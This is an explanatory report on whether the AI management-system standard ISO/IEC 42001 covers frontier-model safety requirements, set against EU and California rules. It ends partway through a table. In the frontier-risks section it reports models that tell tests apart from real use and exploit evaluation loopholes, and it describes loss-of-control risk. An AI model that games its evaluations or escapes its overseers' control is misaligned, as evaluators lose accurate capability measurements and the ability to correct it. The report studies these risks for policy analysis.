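# Do AI management-system standards cover frontier model safety requirements?

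## What are management-system standards and frontier safety requirements?

A management-system standard sets requirements for how an organisation plans, runs, checks and improves its work. The international standard for artificial intelligence is ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in December 2023. A company that develops or uses AI can adopt it and have an outside auditor certify that the company meets its requirements. Frontier safety requirements come mainly from laws and AI developers' own policies, and they concern only the most capable general-purpose models. They cover, for example, how to assess how much a model could help someone build a biological weapon, and what the developer has to do if it could help a lot.

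People may assume that an AI developer's certificate answers those questions too. Whether it does depends on what the standards contain and what kind of document a standard is. The two bodies' rulebook for drafters, ISO/IEC (2021), defines a standard as a document that a recognised body has approved by consensus and that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. Standards are voluntary unless something outside them, such as a statute or a contract, makes them binding by referring to them.

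### Four kinds of standard

A company that makes ladders might work to two very different standards. One is ISO 9001, a quality-management standard that sets requirements for how the company runs. It has more than one million user organisations in 189 countries, according to *ISO 9001:2026*, a page from the American standards body ANSI. The other is a strength standard, which requires a ladder to carry a given load for a given time without breaking. The final draft of the newest edition of ISO 9001, ISO's *Quality management systems* (2026), describes all its requirements as generic and meant for any organisation, whatever its size or product, so it could hardly state what weight a rung must bear. A company can hold an ISO 9001 certificate and make weak ladders, provided that it makes them as planned and that no customer or law requires stronger ones.

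Management-system standards share a method, the plan-do-check-act cycle. The ladder maker sets an objective and identifies obstacles (plan), runs production accordingly (do), measures the results and audits itself (check), and corrects what went wrong before starting again (act). The cycle does not specify how demanding the objective should be. If the company aims for fewer than one returned ladder per thousand, the auditor checks whether it counted the returns and acted on them.

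The standards also share a structure. *A quick introduction to management system standards*, from the British standards body BSI, lists its main parts, which include the organisation's context, leadership, planning, support and operation. Under ISO/IEC's *Harmonized approach for management system standards* (2021), the standards share clause numbers and titles, core definitions and some text. ISO/IEC 42001 follows this structure, which is convenient for a company that already runs a quality or information-security system. It also means that part of its text is the same as in standards on energy use and bribery prevention.

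Risk-management standards are narrower and cover how an organisation assesses and treats risk. ISO 31000 is the general standard, and ISO/IEC 23894 is its counterpart for AI. Pouget and Zuhdi (2024), in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, describe the usual procedure. An assessor lists the hazards that could arise from using or misusing a product, rates the severity and likelihood of each hazardous situation, and looks up the pair of ratings in a grid, typically three by three or five by five. A written policy states which cells of the grid are acceptable. Risks in the other cells need safeguards, and the risk that remains afterwards is called residual risk. Under both standards, the organisation sets its own risk criteria, the terms on which it accepts or refuses a risk. Pouget and Zuhdi, who were looking at harms to fundamental rights, found no meaningful guidance in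 either standard on how to set these criteria.

Product-safety standards do specify how safe a product must be. When safety depends on electronics or software working correctly, engineers call it functional safety, and the main standard is IEC 61508. It assigns one of four "safety integrity levels" based on the risk a failure would pose, and the level determines the performance the system must achieve. The car and medical-device industries have adapted the same idea.

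Test-method standards specify how to measure something. For a ladder, they specify where on the rung to place the load and how long to leave it there. Pouget and Zuhdi give a more demanding example, a European Commission specification for medical tests that diagnose infections such as HIV. It specifies how many experiments to run, whether a layperson or an expert administers the test, and which metrics to record. It also sets the thresholds a product must exceed, so it combines a test method with a product requirement. The different kinds of standard routinely depend on one another. A load limit means little until people agree how to apply the load, and having both does little good if the factory skips the test when it is busy. Management systems are meant to catch such lapses.

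AI standards lean heavily towards process. Pouget and Zuhdi observed in March 2024 that many of them concentrate on governance, transparency and human control but are vague on technical specifications. They attribute this to the difficulty of validating machine-learning systems. Engineers can check each component of conventional software separately and then validate the combination, but they can't divide a machine-learning system this way. Its developers have to judge it by extensive testing, which is a poor guide to how it will behave in untested situations.

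### "Shall", "should" and the certificate

In documents that follow the ISO/IEC drafting rules, "shall" marks a requirement, which an organization must meet to claim conformity. "Should" marks a recommendation, and "may" marks a permission. If a document says a developer "should consider" suspending a risky training run, the developer can therefore conform without ever considering it.

Two other ISO/IEC drafting rules matter for AI. First, requirements should state performance instead of design wherever possible. In ISO/IEC's example of a table, "four wooden legs" is a design requirement, while a test of stability and strength under stated conditions is a performance requirement. Second, every requirement should be objectively verifiable. Drafters may not write "sufficiently strong", and they may not specify a product's reliability if no known test could check the claim in a reasonably short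 time.

The rule on verifiability excludes a requirement such as "the model shall not give a novice meaningful help in making a pathogen" unless the committee can name a test for it. The rule allows "the developer shall assess whether the model could help a novice make a pathogen, and shall document the result", because an auditor can ask to see the document. This is probably a second reason, in addition to the technical one, why AI standards contain so many requirements about process.

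A company can be certified only against a document that contains requirements. ISO's *What’s the difference between A 'Type A' and 'Type B' MSS?* calls management-system standards with requirements Type A and those with guidance alone Type B, and lists the AI standard as Type A. ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 are guidance, so companies cannot be certified against them. Evidence of conformity usually comes from an audit. The company itself or an outside party such as a customer can conduct one, but certification is based on an audit by a third party independent of both.

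ISO defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. Accreditation is formal recognition by another independent body that the certifier works to international standards. For certifiers of management systems, the relevant standard is ISO/IEC 17021-1, which ISO's *How to become a certification body* strongly recommends. Accreditation is voluntary, and ISO does not certify anyone itself. Since a certificate can cover either a product or a system, the first thing to check is which one the auditor examined. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers a management system, and its stated scope may include only part of the company.

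### How a consensus standard comes about

Committees of national standards bodies develop international standards. The committee for AI is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, which first met in April 2018. Under the current procedures (ISO/IEC, 2026), two-thirds of the participating members that vote must approve a new project, and at least four or five of them, depending on the size of the committee, must nominate experts. A working group then writes a draft and the national bodies comment on it, over several rounds if necessary.

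After that, the text goes to all ISO members for a vote, and normally to a second vote on the final draft. Under ISO's rules, passing either vote requires two-thirds of the committee's participating members to be in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast to be against. Consensus therefore doesn't require unanimity, but just over a quarter of the voters can block a text. This makes it hard to include a contested number, especially because drafters may include only what is suitable for international acceptance. Pouget and Zuhdi report that European standard setters were reluctant to set acceptable levels of risk to fundamental rights because they felt they lacked both the expertise and the authority.

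The process is also slow. ISO/IEC cancel a project that has not reached the final vote within 36 months, with one possible extension of up to a year. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) record that ISO/IEC 42001 had an advisory group in October 2019, approval of a justification study in April 2020 and a project plan in October 2020. ISO/IEC published the standard more than three years after the plan. Revision can take longer still. ISO did not replace the 2015 edition of ISO 9001 until 16 September 2026, and Global ACI, the international authority on accreditation, has set a three-year transition. New accredited certificates can still use the 2015 edition before 31 March 2028.

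ISO and IEC also have faster routes to publication. They can publish a Technical Specification when a subject is still developing technically or full agreement cannot be reached, and a Publicly Available Specification when the market need is urgent. A Technical Specification may contain requirements, so a committee that chooses this route is not limited to giving advice.

### Frontier models and their risks

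A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is at or near the highest current level of capability and could have capabilities that endanger public safety. "General-purpose" means that it can perform a wide variety of tasks, from writing software to answering chemistry questions. The set of frontier models changes as the technology advances, so a standard that defined them by the abilities of one year's models would soon describe ordinary models.

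Discussion of frontier safety focuses mainly on four severe risks. The first is that a model could help people make biological or chemical weapons. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices making such weapons. The second risk is that a model could find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. The report cites evidence from AI companies that criminals and state-associated groups already use AI tools in cyberattacks. The third is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. The fourth is automated AI research, which the report treats as a way in which progress could accelerate dramatically. Faster progress is a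 safety concern because it shortens the time between one round of tests and a much more capable model.

Ordinary product safety methods fit these risks badly because they start from a product's intended use. An assessor can list the ways people use a ladder, including foolish ones, and rate each one. A model with no single intended use has too many possible uses to list, so frontier safety work tends to start from what the model can do.

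The severity scale is another difficulty. In Pouget and Zuhdi's example, the top level covers serious injury, permanent impairment and death. This is reasonable for a medical device, but it would put one death and a pandemic in the same row of the grid. Manufacturers also customarily reduce risk first through safe design, then through guards, and then through information for the user, which is useless against a user who intends harm.

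The EU's AI Act, like other product legislation, sets requirements that a company must meet before it places a product on the market. A frontier model can cause harm before then, if someone steals a copy or while its own developer is using it. Testing before release can also be less reliable for models than for products such as ladders, which behave the same in tests as in use. Bengio and colleagues found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release.

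### Two tests of coverage

Frontier safety rules and company frameworks contain many requirements. Two of them are a good test of whether a standard covers frontier safety, because each is specific enough that a reader can check whether the standard includes it.

The first is a quantitative safety margin: a deliberate distance, stated as a number, between the estimated level of risk or capability and the limit. If E is the estimate, L the limit and m the margin, the developer may carry on only while

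E + m ≤ L.

The margin below a capability limit has to cover at least the error in the estimate and any change before the next one. Suppose the limit is 100 on some scale, tests could underestimate the model's capability by 10 points, and the model could gain 15 more before the next test. The margin is then 25, and the developer has to act when measured capability reaches 75. These numbers are invented, and real ones are difficult to find because they require a scale on which both the limit and the error are meaningful, as kilograms are for the load on a ladder.

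The second requirement is a defined halt control, meaning a rule and a mechanism, set in advance, that stop training, internal use or release when a stated condition is met. Management's general power to stop a project does not qualify, because it does not specify when anyone must use it. Without a halt control, a margin has no effect, because work can continue after the estimate passes 75.

A standard can "cover" a safety measure in three senses. It may require the measure, so that no company can conform without it. It may merely permit the measure, so that a company can add it without breaking any clause. Or it may make the measure auditable. In that case, once a company has adopted the measure as its own rule, or a law has imposed it, the standard obliges the company to follow it and keep records, and an auditor can report a failure.

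ISO 9001 shows how much requiring something differs from making it auditable. It lets a company decide that its ladders must hold 150 kilograms, but does not impose that figure. If the company sets it, or a customer insists on it, an auditor can ask for the load tests and object if they are missing. To outsiders, a finding that the company tests every ladder to its limit looks much like a finding that the limit is high enough, but the company chose the limit and can choose a lower one next year. Similarly, if a standard covers halt controls only by making them auditable, two AI developers can hold the same certificate even though one of them has no rule for stopping at all.

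## What does ISO/IEC 42001 require of an AI developer?

ISO/IEC 42001 is 51 pages long, and about twelve of those pages set out the requirements that every certified organisation must meet. These are clauses 4 to 10 in the contents list of iTeh Standards' *Information technology* (2025), a Slovenian edition of the English text. Annex A adds four pages of controls, which are measures for changing a risk, and Annex B has 25 pages of guidance on putting them in place. The standard applies to any organisation that provides or uses products or services with AI in them, so the requirements are the same for a frontier developer and a dental practice that uses an AI booking assistant.

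According to its introduction, the standard "avoids specific guidance on management processes". Organisations can combine other standards, accepted frameworks and their own experience to build processes such as risk management.

### Context, scope and leadership

Under clause 4, a developer has to determine the internal and external issues that affect its AI management system and consider the intended purpose of its AI systems. Climate change is the only specific issue that the clause requires every organization to consider. The developer also has to determine its role, for example as a producer that builds models or a provider that sells access to them. It then identifies its interested parties and their requirements, and decides which of those requirements the management system will address.

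Next the company sets the scope of its management system. Where the organisation belongs to a larger entity, the standard defines "organization" as only the part within the scope, and "top management" as the people who run that part. A company could therefore put its business chat product in scope and leave out the team that trains the model behind it. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* addresses whether a company can certify a single department, and describes the concept of organisation as "quite flexible". The auditor checks that the scope is documented and that the company considered its issues and interested parties when setting it.

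Clause 5 makes top management responsible for an AI policy and for assigning roles. The policy has to include a commitment to meet "applicable requirements", which is the main way legal duties become part of the management system. If a statute requires a developer to set capability thresholds, the policy commits the developer to setting them, and an auditor can ask how it has done so. Without such a statute, the policy does not have to mention dangerous capabilities.

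### Risk criteria and risk assessment

Clause 6 matters most for frontier safety because it covers how the developer decides which risks are acceptable. Clause 6.1.1 requires the developer to "establish and maintain AI risk criteria" that support telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, assessing risks, treating them and assessing their impacts. The clause does not specify a scale or a maximum severity.

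A note to the clause refers readers to ISO/IEC 23894 and a governance standard for help in determining how much risk "an organization is willing to pursue or retain". The standard therefore relies on the organisation's own risk tolerance, even where outsiders would suffer the harm. Another note makes the organisation responsible for adopting a "vision of risk" suited to its context. The standard also defines risk very broadly, as the "effect of uncertainty", whether good or bad. This definition covers both a disappointing product launch and a pandemic.

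An auditor can check that the company has risk criteria, keeps them up to date and can use them to tell acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. Criteria that made every risk acceptable would probably fail the last check, but the clause sets almost no other limit on how lenient they can be.

Clause 6.1.2 requires the developer to identify risks that help or hinder the AI objectives it sets for itself under clause 6.2. For each risk, it must assess the possible consequences for the organisation, individuals and societies and, "where applicable", the realistic likelihood. It then determines a level of risk, compares that level with its criteria and ranks the risks for treatment. The level does not have to be a number. The words "where applicable" are reasonable for an event that has never happened, such as an AI-assisted pandemic, because there is no frequency data. However, they also allow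 a developer to rate its gravest risks without estimating how probable they are.

The clause contains one fairly demanding technical requirement. Repeated assessments must be able to produce "consistent, valid and comparable results". A developer that judged biological risk by asking its model ten trivia questions would have trouble defending the result as valid. But the standard doesn't name a valid test, so the auditor has to argue from general principles with a company that probably knows the subject better. "Comparable" most naturally refers to one company's successive assessments, so two companies can use scales that have nothing in common.

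### Risk treatment, residual risk and the statement of applicability

Once the developer knows which risks fail its criteria, clause 6.1.3 requires it to choose how to treat them and determine all the controls it needs. The developer then compares those controls with Annex A to check that it has omitted nothing necessary, and adds its own controls where the annex falls short. Finally, it writes a treatment plan.

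The organisation also produces a statement of applicability, a document that lists the necessary controls and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. It can exclude a control because its risk assessment found no need for it, or because no outside rule requires it. Annex A therefore functions as a checklist, although it is formally part of the requirements. Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Requirements Explained* (2025) points out that not every control in the annex is mandatory. Auditors look at whether the chosen controls fit the organisation's treatment strategy, whether it had good reason to omit the others, and whether it documented any additions. Google Cloud's customer page, *ISO/IEC 42001*, states that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls".

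Lenient risk criteria therefore leave fewer risks to treat, so fewer controls are necessary and the statement of applicability can be shorter. Every exclusion will still be properly justified, because the risk assessment found the control unnecessary.

Clause 6.1.3 requires "the designated management" to approve the risk treatment plan and accept the risks that remain after treatment. The company chooses who this is. The clause doesn't limit how much risk that person may accept, and it doesn't require a board vote or the agreement of anyone outside the company. An auditor can ask who signed and whether that person had the authority to do so.

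A note to the standard's definition of a control states that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect", and clause 6.1.1 requires the organisation to plan how it will evaluate whether its actions work. A developer that relies on a filter to block questions about pathogens must therefore plan how to evaluate the filter, but it decides for itself how well the filter has to perform.

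### The impact assessment

Clause 6.1.4 also requires the developer to define a process for assessing how the development, provision or use of its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and societies. The assessment must cover the consequences of deployment, intended use and "foreseeable misuse". The developer has to document the result and consider it in the risk assessment.

A frontier developer would find it harder to ignore weapons risks under this clause than under any other. Using a capable model to plan a biological attack is a foreseeable misuse by any ordinary reading, especially for a company that has tested for it. An auditor would have grounds for a finding if the impact assessment left it out. Loss of control fits less neatly, since a system that acts against its developer's intentions is neither in intended use nor obviously being misused. The assessment would have to include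 it as a consequence of deployment.

The clause is less clear about harm before release. Its first sentence mentions development, but the sentence that lists what the assessment must determine begins with deployment. A developer could reasonably read the clause as covering the theft of a model during training or its use inside the company, or as applying only from deployment onward.

The duty to "consider" the results is also light. An auditor can ask for evidence that the risk assessors saw the impact assessment. But the assessors meet the duty even if they read that the model could contribute to mass casualties and then rate the risk acceptable under their criteria. The public may never learn of this, because the organisation decides whether to disclose the result and to whom.

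### Operation, evaluation and improvement

Clauses 7 to 10 cover putting the plans into practice. Clause 7 covers resources, competence, communication and records. Competence matters more for frontier safety than its listing as a support function suggests, because a company that rates biological risks needs people who know biology. An auditor can ask for evidence that the company has them.

Clause 8 requires the developer to carry out the risk assessments, risk treatments and impact assessments it planned under clause 6. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance vendor, these are due at defined intervals or when something changes, with an impact assessment before deployment and after significant changes. The developer sets the interval. If a model's abilities grow quickly during training, an annual assessment could be badly out of date for most of the year, although a significant change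 should trigger a new one. The developer also largely decides which changes are significant.

Clause 9 requires the developer to monitor and measure its performance, audit itself and report the results to top management. Clause 10 requires it to correct nonconformities and improve. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, auditors want written proof at this stage, such as operational logs, test records and evidence that the developer took corrective action when a system missed its acceptance criteria.

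A nonconformity is the "non-fulfilment of a requirement", and a corrective action removes its cause. A dangerous model is therefore a nonconformity only if releasing it broke a rule, and where no law applies, the company wrote that rule itself.

### The Annex A controls closest to frontier safety

Annex A groups its controls under nine headings, from AI policies (A.2) to relations with suppliers and customers (A.10). *Implementation of 42001*, a set of University of Edinburgh lecture slides, notes that the controls use "shall", while the guidance in Annex B mostly uses "should". It adds that the life-cycle controls put requirements on the process but "leave many details undefined". The table lists the controls nearest to frontier safety. Each applies only if the developer has included it in its statement of applicability.

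| Control | What the developer must do | What it decides for itself | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.5.5, societal impact | Assess and document how its systems could affect society | Which effects to examine and how serious they are | The written assessment and its use in decisions |
| A.6.2.4, verification and validation | Define and document tests, with criteria for their use | The tests and the pass marks | Test records and the response to failures |
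| A.6.2.5, deployment | Write a deployment plan and meet "appropriate requirements" first | What those requirements are | The plan, the results and the sign-offs |
| A.6.2.6, operation and monitoring | Define and document monitoring, repairs, updates and support | What to measure, how often, and when to step in | Monitoring logs and records of repairs |
| A.8.4, communication of incidents | Plan how to tell users about incidents | What counts as an incident and how fast to report it, within the law | The plan and any notices sent |
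| A.9.2 to A.9.4, responsible use | Set processes and objectives for using AI, and use systems as intended | The objectives, the approvals and the degree of human oversight | Approvals, usage logs and oversight records |

Dangerous-capability tests seem to fit most naturally under the control on verification and validation. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that it serves its intended use. *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Gap Analysis*, a plain-English guide from the certification body ISOQAR, describes this control as regular assessments of whether the system reaches minimum performance levels. Frontier evaluations instead test whether a model has become too capable at something outside its intended use. ISOQAR lists safety among the evaluation criteria, and a developer is free to include maximums in its own criteria, but a company that sets only minimums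 could still satisfy the control.

The control also leaves largely open what happens after a failed test. In its checklist for companies, ISOQAR says the organisation should reassess the system's intended use, adjust its performance standards and mitigate any impact on people. Adjusting a performance standard is sensible if a translation tool misses a needlessly high accuracy target, but for a dangerous capability it would mean moving the limit because the model had crossed it. The checklist has no official standing, so its wording should not be given too much weight, but nothing in the control itself rules out moving the limit.

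The deployment control is stricter. AvISO, a British consultancy, reproduces the guidance on "release criteria", the conditions a system must meet before release. These can include required tests, performance targets, user testing, and management approvals. Once a developer has set such conditions, releasing a model that fails them is a nonconformity. Because this gives the auditor something definite to examine, the control is probably the most useful one in the annex for frontier safety. But the standard sets no minimum for "appropriate requirements", and the control covers deployment, not training runs.

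ISOQAR describes monitoring mainly as a way to keep a product working. It covers errors, drift in the data, retraining, and attacks such as data poisoning. A developer that wants to watch for users assembling a cyberattack has to add that itself. The incident communication plan is similarly limited. It concerns notices to users, though ISOQAR also mentions notifying authorities where the law requires it.

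The controls on societal impact and responsible use are broader than their titles suggest. ISOQAR's examples of societal harm include misinformation, election interference and bias in the justice system, with health and the economy among the areas to consider. Weapons aren't among the examples, but the wording is broad enough to include them. The responsible-use controls cover an organisation's own use of AI, including systems it built. They would therefore apply to a frontier developer whose staff use an unreleased model to write code, if this work is within the scope of the management system.

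Control A.3.3 also fits frontier safety with hardly any adaptation. AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024), which matches the annex to a separate testing framework, lists it as "Reporting of concerns". ISOQAR describes a confidential or anonymous channel to staff with the authority to investigate, with protection from reprisals. An engineer who thinks a safety test was rigged could use it to report the problem.

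Guides for companies seeking certification sometimes attribute more to the standard than it contains. CertPro's *ISO 42001 AI Lifecycle Requirements* lists a control "A.6.7" on decommissioning, and ISO 42001 Consultant cites a "Clause 8.5" on the AI life cycle. Neither exists, since Clause 8 ends at 8.4 and the life-cycle controls end at A.6.2.8, which concerns event logs. NIST, the US standards agency, matched its own provision on decommissioning to B.6.2.6, the guidance on operation and monitoring. No control in Annex A is specifically about halting a system, though the deployment control and the guidance on handling failures come closest. A guide that derives a duty to halt from the annex should therefore be able to quote the text it relies on.

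### Two developers, one model

Suppose two companies train a model together and each sells it under its own name. In a trial, novices with internet access get 20 of 100 steps right when planning how to produce a dangerous virus. With the model's help they get 35 right. The strict developer's criteria make any gain above 5 steps unacceptable. The lenient developer's criteria make the risk unacceptable only if a novice gets all 100 right. (The figures are invented, and a real trial would be much messier.)

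Both companies put the model in scope, adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. In their impact assessments, both write that someone could misuse the model to cause mass deaths. In their risk assessments, both rely on the same trial, rate the severity equally high and record the same gain of 15 steps.

They reach different conclusions when they compare the result with their criteria. The strict developer finds the risk unacceptable, so it trains the model to refuse such questions, adds a filter and repeats the trial. The gain falls to 3 steps, a manager accepts the residual risk and the developer releases the model. The lenient developer finds the risk acceptable and records that no treatment is necessary. A manager signs, and the developer releases the model without a filter.

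At both the strict developer and the lenient one, an auditor finds criteria, an assessment, a treatment plan, a justified list of controls, a signature and a release that met its conditions. The lenient developer's treatment plan is shorter, but both companies have done what they wrote down, and both can receive a certificate.

Three provisions of ISO/IEC 42001 could have distinguished a lenient developer from a strict one. Clause 6.1.1 requires criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, but it doesn't specify any risks the criteria must reject or require them to be at least as strict as an external reference. Clause 6.1.3 could have limited residual risk or allowed only an independent body to accept the gravest risks. Either rule would have caught the lenient developer, even if its criteria stayed the same. Control A.6.2.5 could have defined "appropriate requirements"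 to include a limit on dangerous capabilities.

To find a nonconformity, an auditor must identify a requirement that the developer failed to meet. If the auditor objects that releasing such a model without a filter can't be "appropriate" in the ordinary sense of the word, the developer can answer that its requirements followed from its risk assessment, as the standard provides for. A determined auditor might still make the lenient developer uncomfortable.

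The definition of a requirement includes needs that are "generally implied" by custom or common practice. If every other frontier developer filtered questions about viruses, the public might therefore be said to expect the lenient developer to do the same. But clause 4.2 lets the organisation determine which requirements of interested parties its management system will address, so the lenient developer can acknowledge the expectation and decline to include it.

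The outcome would change if a statute prohibited releasing models that gave novices a gain of more than 5 steps. The lenient developer's own policy would then commit it to complying, and an auditor could ask for evidence that it had. The statute would set the limit, and the standard would help to check that the developer observed it.

Suppose the strict developer's filter works less well than expected, the gain falls only to 8 steps, and a manager releases the model anyway. The auditor would have a nonconformity to report for that developer but none for the lenient one, whose model gives a gain of 15 steps. A company that cares mainly about keeping its certificate therefore has a reason to write undemanding criteria, although customers, insurers and its own staff may push for stricter ones.

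The drafters deliberately left out requirements such as a limit on how much a model may help with viruses. Like ISO 9001, the standard has to suit every kind of organisation, including dental practices, which have no use for such a limit.

### Who certifies the certifiers

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. According to AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)*, these requirements cover the bodies' competence, independence and procedures, and ensure that certificates from different accredited bodies mean the same thing. This should help with the problem of auditors who know information security but have never seen a model evaluation, and so are poorly placed to judge whether a risk assessment is valid.

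ISO/IEC 42006 doesn't affect the case of the two developers. It governs the auditor, who still audits against ISO/IEC 42001, so better auditors will apply the same clauses more reliably. The lenient developer's certificate and the strict developer's would both show that the company runs a management system that meets the standard.

### What frontier developers' certificates cover

At least four companies that develop frontier models hold certificates, and their scopes differ considerably.

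Microsoft's certificate has the narrowest scope. Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* lists two services in scope, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. Both are office tools that use large language models, and the overview doesn't list the training of those models as in scope. Mastermind, which is accredited by the International Accreditation Service, issued the certificate (Microsoft, 2025).

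Google Cloud's certificate covers Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app. Manfra (2024), the head of risk and compliance at Google Cloud, announced it in December 2024, before ISO/IEC 42006 came out. The list of certified products doesn't include Google DeepMind, the laboratory that develops the Gemini models, so readers can't infer from the list that anyone audited how the laboratory decides whether a new model is too dangerous to release.

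OpenAI describes the widest scope. *Security & privacy* places OpenAI's "consumer and business AI products and models" within the scope of the company's management system, names OpenAI as both producer and provider, and displays a badge for ISO 42001 certification. The mention of models and of the producer's role suggests that the scope includes development. It is less clear whether it includes models that OpenAI uses only in-house, since "products and models" could refer only to what the company sells. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), a table of security and privacy standards, doesn't include ISO/IEC 42001, so it doesn't break down the certification's scope by product.

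Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025. It was issued by Schellman, which is accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board. Anthropic (2025) described the certificate as covering "our AI management system", without listing products, and a later Anthropic help page lists it among the credentials for commercial products such as Claude for Work and the company's API. In the announcement, Anthropic called the certificate independent validation of a "comprehensive framework to identify, assess and mitigate potential risks", which is a fair description of what such an audit examines.

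The same announcement stated that the certificate builds on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its frontier safety framework. If Anthropic has written the policy's thresholds into its management system as risk criteria or release conditions, its auditor can check that it keeps to them. If the policy sits outside the system, the auditor has little reason to examine it. The announcement doesn't state which is true, and the statement of applicability would be the place to look.

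Certifiers limit what they claim for their certificates. EY CertifyPoint (2026) certified Google's quality management under ISO 9001 but disclaimed "any form of assurance on the performance of the organization", explaining that the auditors work from samples. The certificate also doesn't authorise anyone to label a product. ISO 9001 is a different standard, but an ISO/IEC 42001 audit is of the same kind.

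### Whether the text will change

The 2023 edition has so far proved stable. The European standards body CEN approved it as a European standard on 13 March 2026 "without any modification", according to the European edition in iTeh Standards' *Information technology*, and national bodies in more than 30 countries had until September 2026 to adopt it. That listing mentions no amendment or successor. ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, so ISO/IEC 42001 is due for review by the end of 2028. ISO may then confirm the existing text, and the committee would still have to draft and vote on any revision. Developers seeking certification in the next few years will therefore probably work to the current clauses.

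## What do frontier safety rules and company frameworks require?

Neither the EU nor any of the three American states with frontier safety laws has set a limit on how much a model may help a novice make a dangerous virus. Their rules name the dangers and oblige large developers to write a plan for dealing with them, but leave most of the limits in the plan to the developer. Even so, the rules and the companies' own frameworks contain eight kinds of requirement that a standard would have to match in order to cover frontier safety. These are named risks, capability thresholds, triggers for evaluation, safeguards, security of model weights, control of internal use, outside assessment and incident reports. (Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model.)

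### From Seoul to statute

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) traces frontier safety frameworks to 2023, when METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, introduced the concept and the first company tried it. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks, and four more joined later. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) lists six signatories that had not, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. The Seoul commitments were voluntary, so the six risked little beyond harm to their reputations.

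Under these frameworks, the developer typically names the capabilities it considers dangerous, sets a threshold for each, tests its models, and promises stronger safeguards once a model reaches a threshold. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, security measures for model weights in eleven, and deployment safeguards in all twelve.

Legislators largely adopted this pattern. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS of nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes up to June 2026, found that all nine call for developers to assess risks, mitigate them, and write and publish a safety framework. California's governor vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and the newer state bills dropped its shutdown requirement. The bills that became law were the modest ones that mirror what companies already do, so the laws largely turn existing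 promises into legal duties.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts binding duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. These providers must evaluate the model, mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act gives little detail on how to do so, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, provides it. The last of the Code's three chapters, Safety and Security, applies only to models with systemic risk. The chapter's ten commitments run from writing a framework to reporting incidents, and each consists of numbered measures.

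The Code can be specific. Measure 4.1, which METR quotes, requires signatories to define measurable tiers of model capability for each systemic risk, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The developer therefore always has another threshold to watch for. The same part of the Code also calls for a safety margin.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act is binding. Stelling and colleagues explain that a provider can demonstrate compliance by signing, and that signatories must give their frameworks to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. A provider that doesn't sign, as Meta did not in 2025, must demonstrate compliance another way. Under the Act's original timetable, the duties began to apply in August 2025 and the Commission's power to fine these providers began in August 2026. The Act lets providers rely on the Code until a harmonised standard exists,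 and only that standard would give them a legal presumption of conformity.

CSIS judges that the EU regime covers more models, risks and harms than any US state law. The state laws define catastrophe by deaths and financial losses, while the EU also counts infrastructure disruption, rights violations and environmental harm.

### California's SB 53 and the weight it gives to standards

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier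 AI framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, the first of which is "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

This provision gives standards some legal weight, but a company only has to describe its approach. It could presumably satisfy the provision by writing that it uses ISO/IEC 42001 for governance and no standard for capability thresholds. The requirement to "comply with" the framework matters more, because a company that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can pursue. So if the framework states that the company's management system meets ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary standard becomes legally enforceable for that company. If someone published a standard with specific capability thresholds, every large frontier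 developer would have to consider what to write about it, and a decision to ignore it would be public.

Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. A framework that promises to act "as appropriate" is also difficult to violate, so it is hard to judge how much the penalty deters companies.

The table lists what SB 53 contains on each of the eight requirements.

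| Requirement | What a large frontier developer must do | What it decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Named risks | Address catastrophic risk as the law defines it | Whether to cover other risks |
| Capability thresholds | Describe how it defines and assesses them | Where they lie and how many there are |
| Evaluation triggers | Describe how it reviews assessments before deployment or extensive internal use | What "extensive" means, and whether to test during training |
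| Safeguards | Describe how it applies mitigations in response to assessments | Which ones, and how well they must work |
| Security of weights | Describe its cybersecurity for unreleased weights | Which attackers it must be able to withstand |
| Internal use | Describe how it manages the risk, and send the state summaries of its assessments, by default every three months | The method of assessment, and another reasonable schedule |
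| Outside assessment | Describe how it uses third parties, and disclose their involvement for each new model | Whether to use them, and for what |
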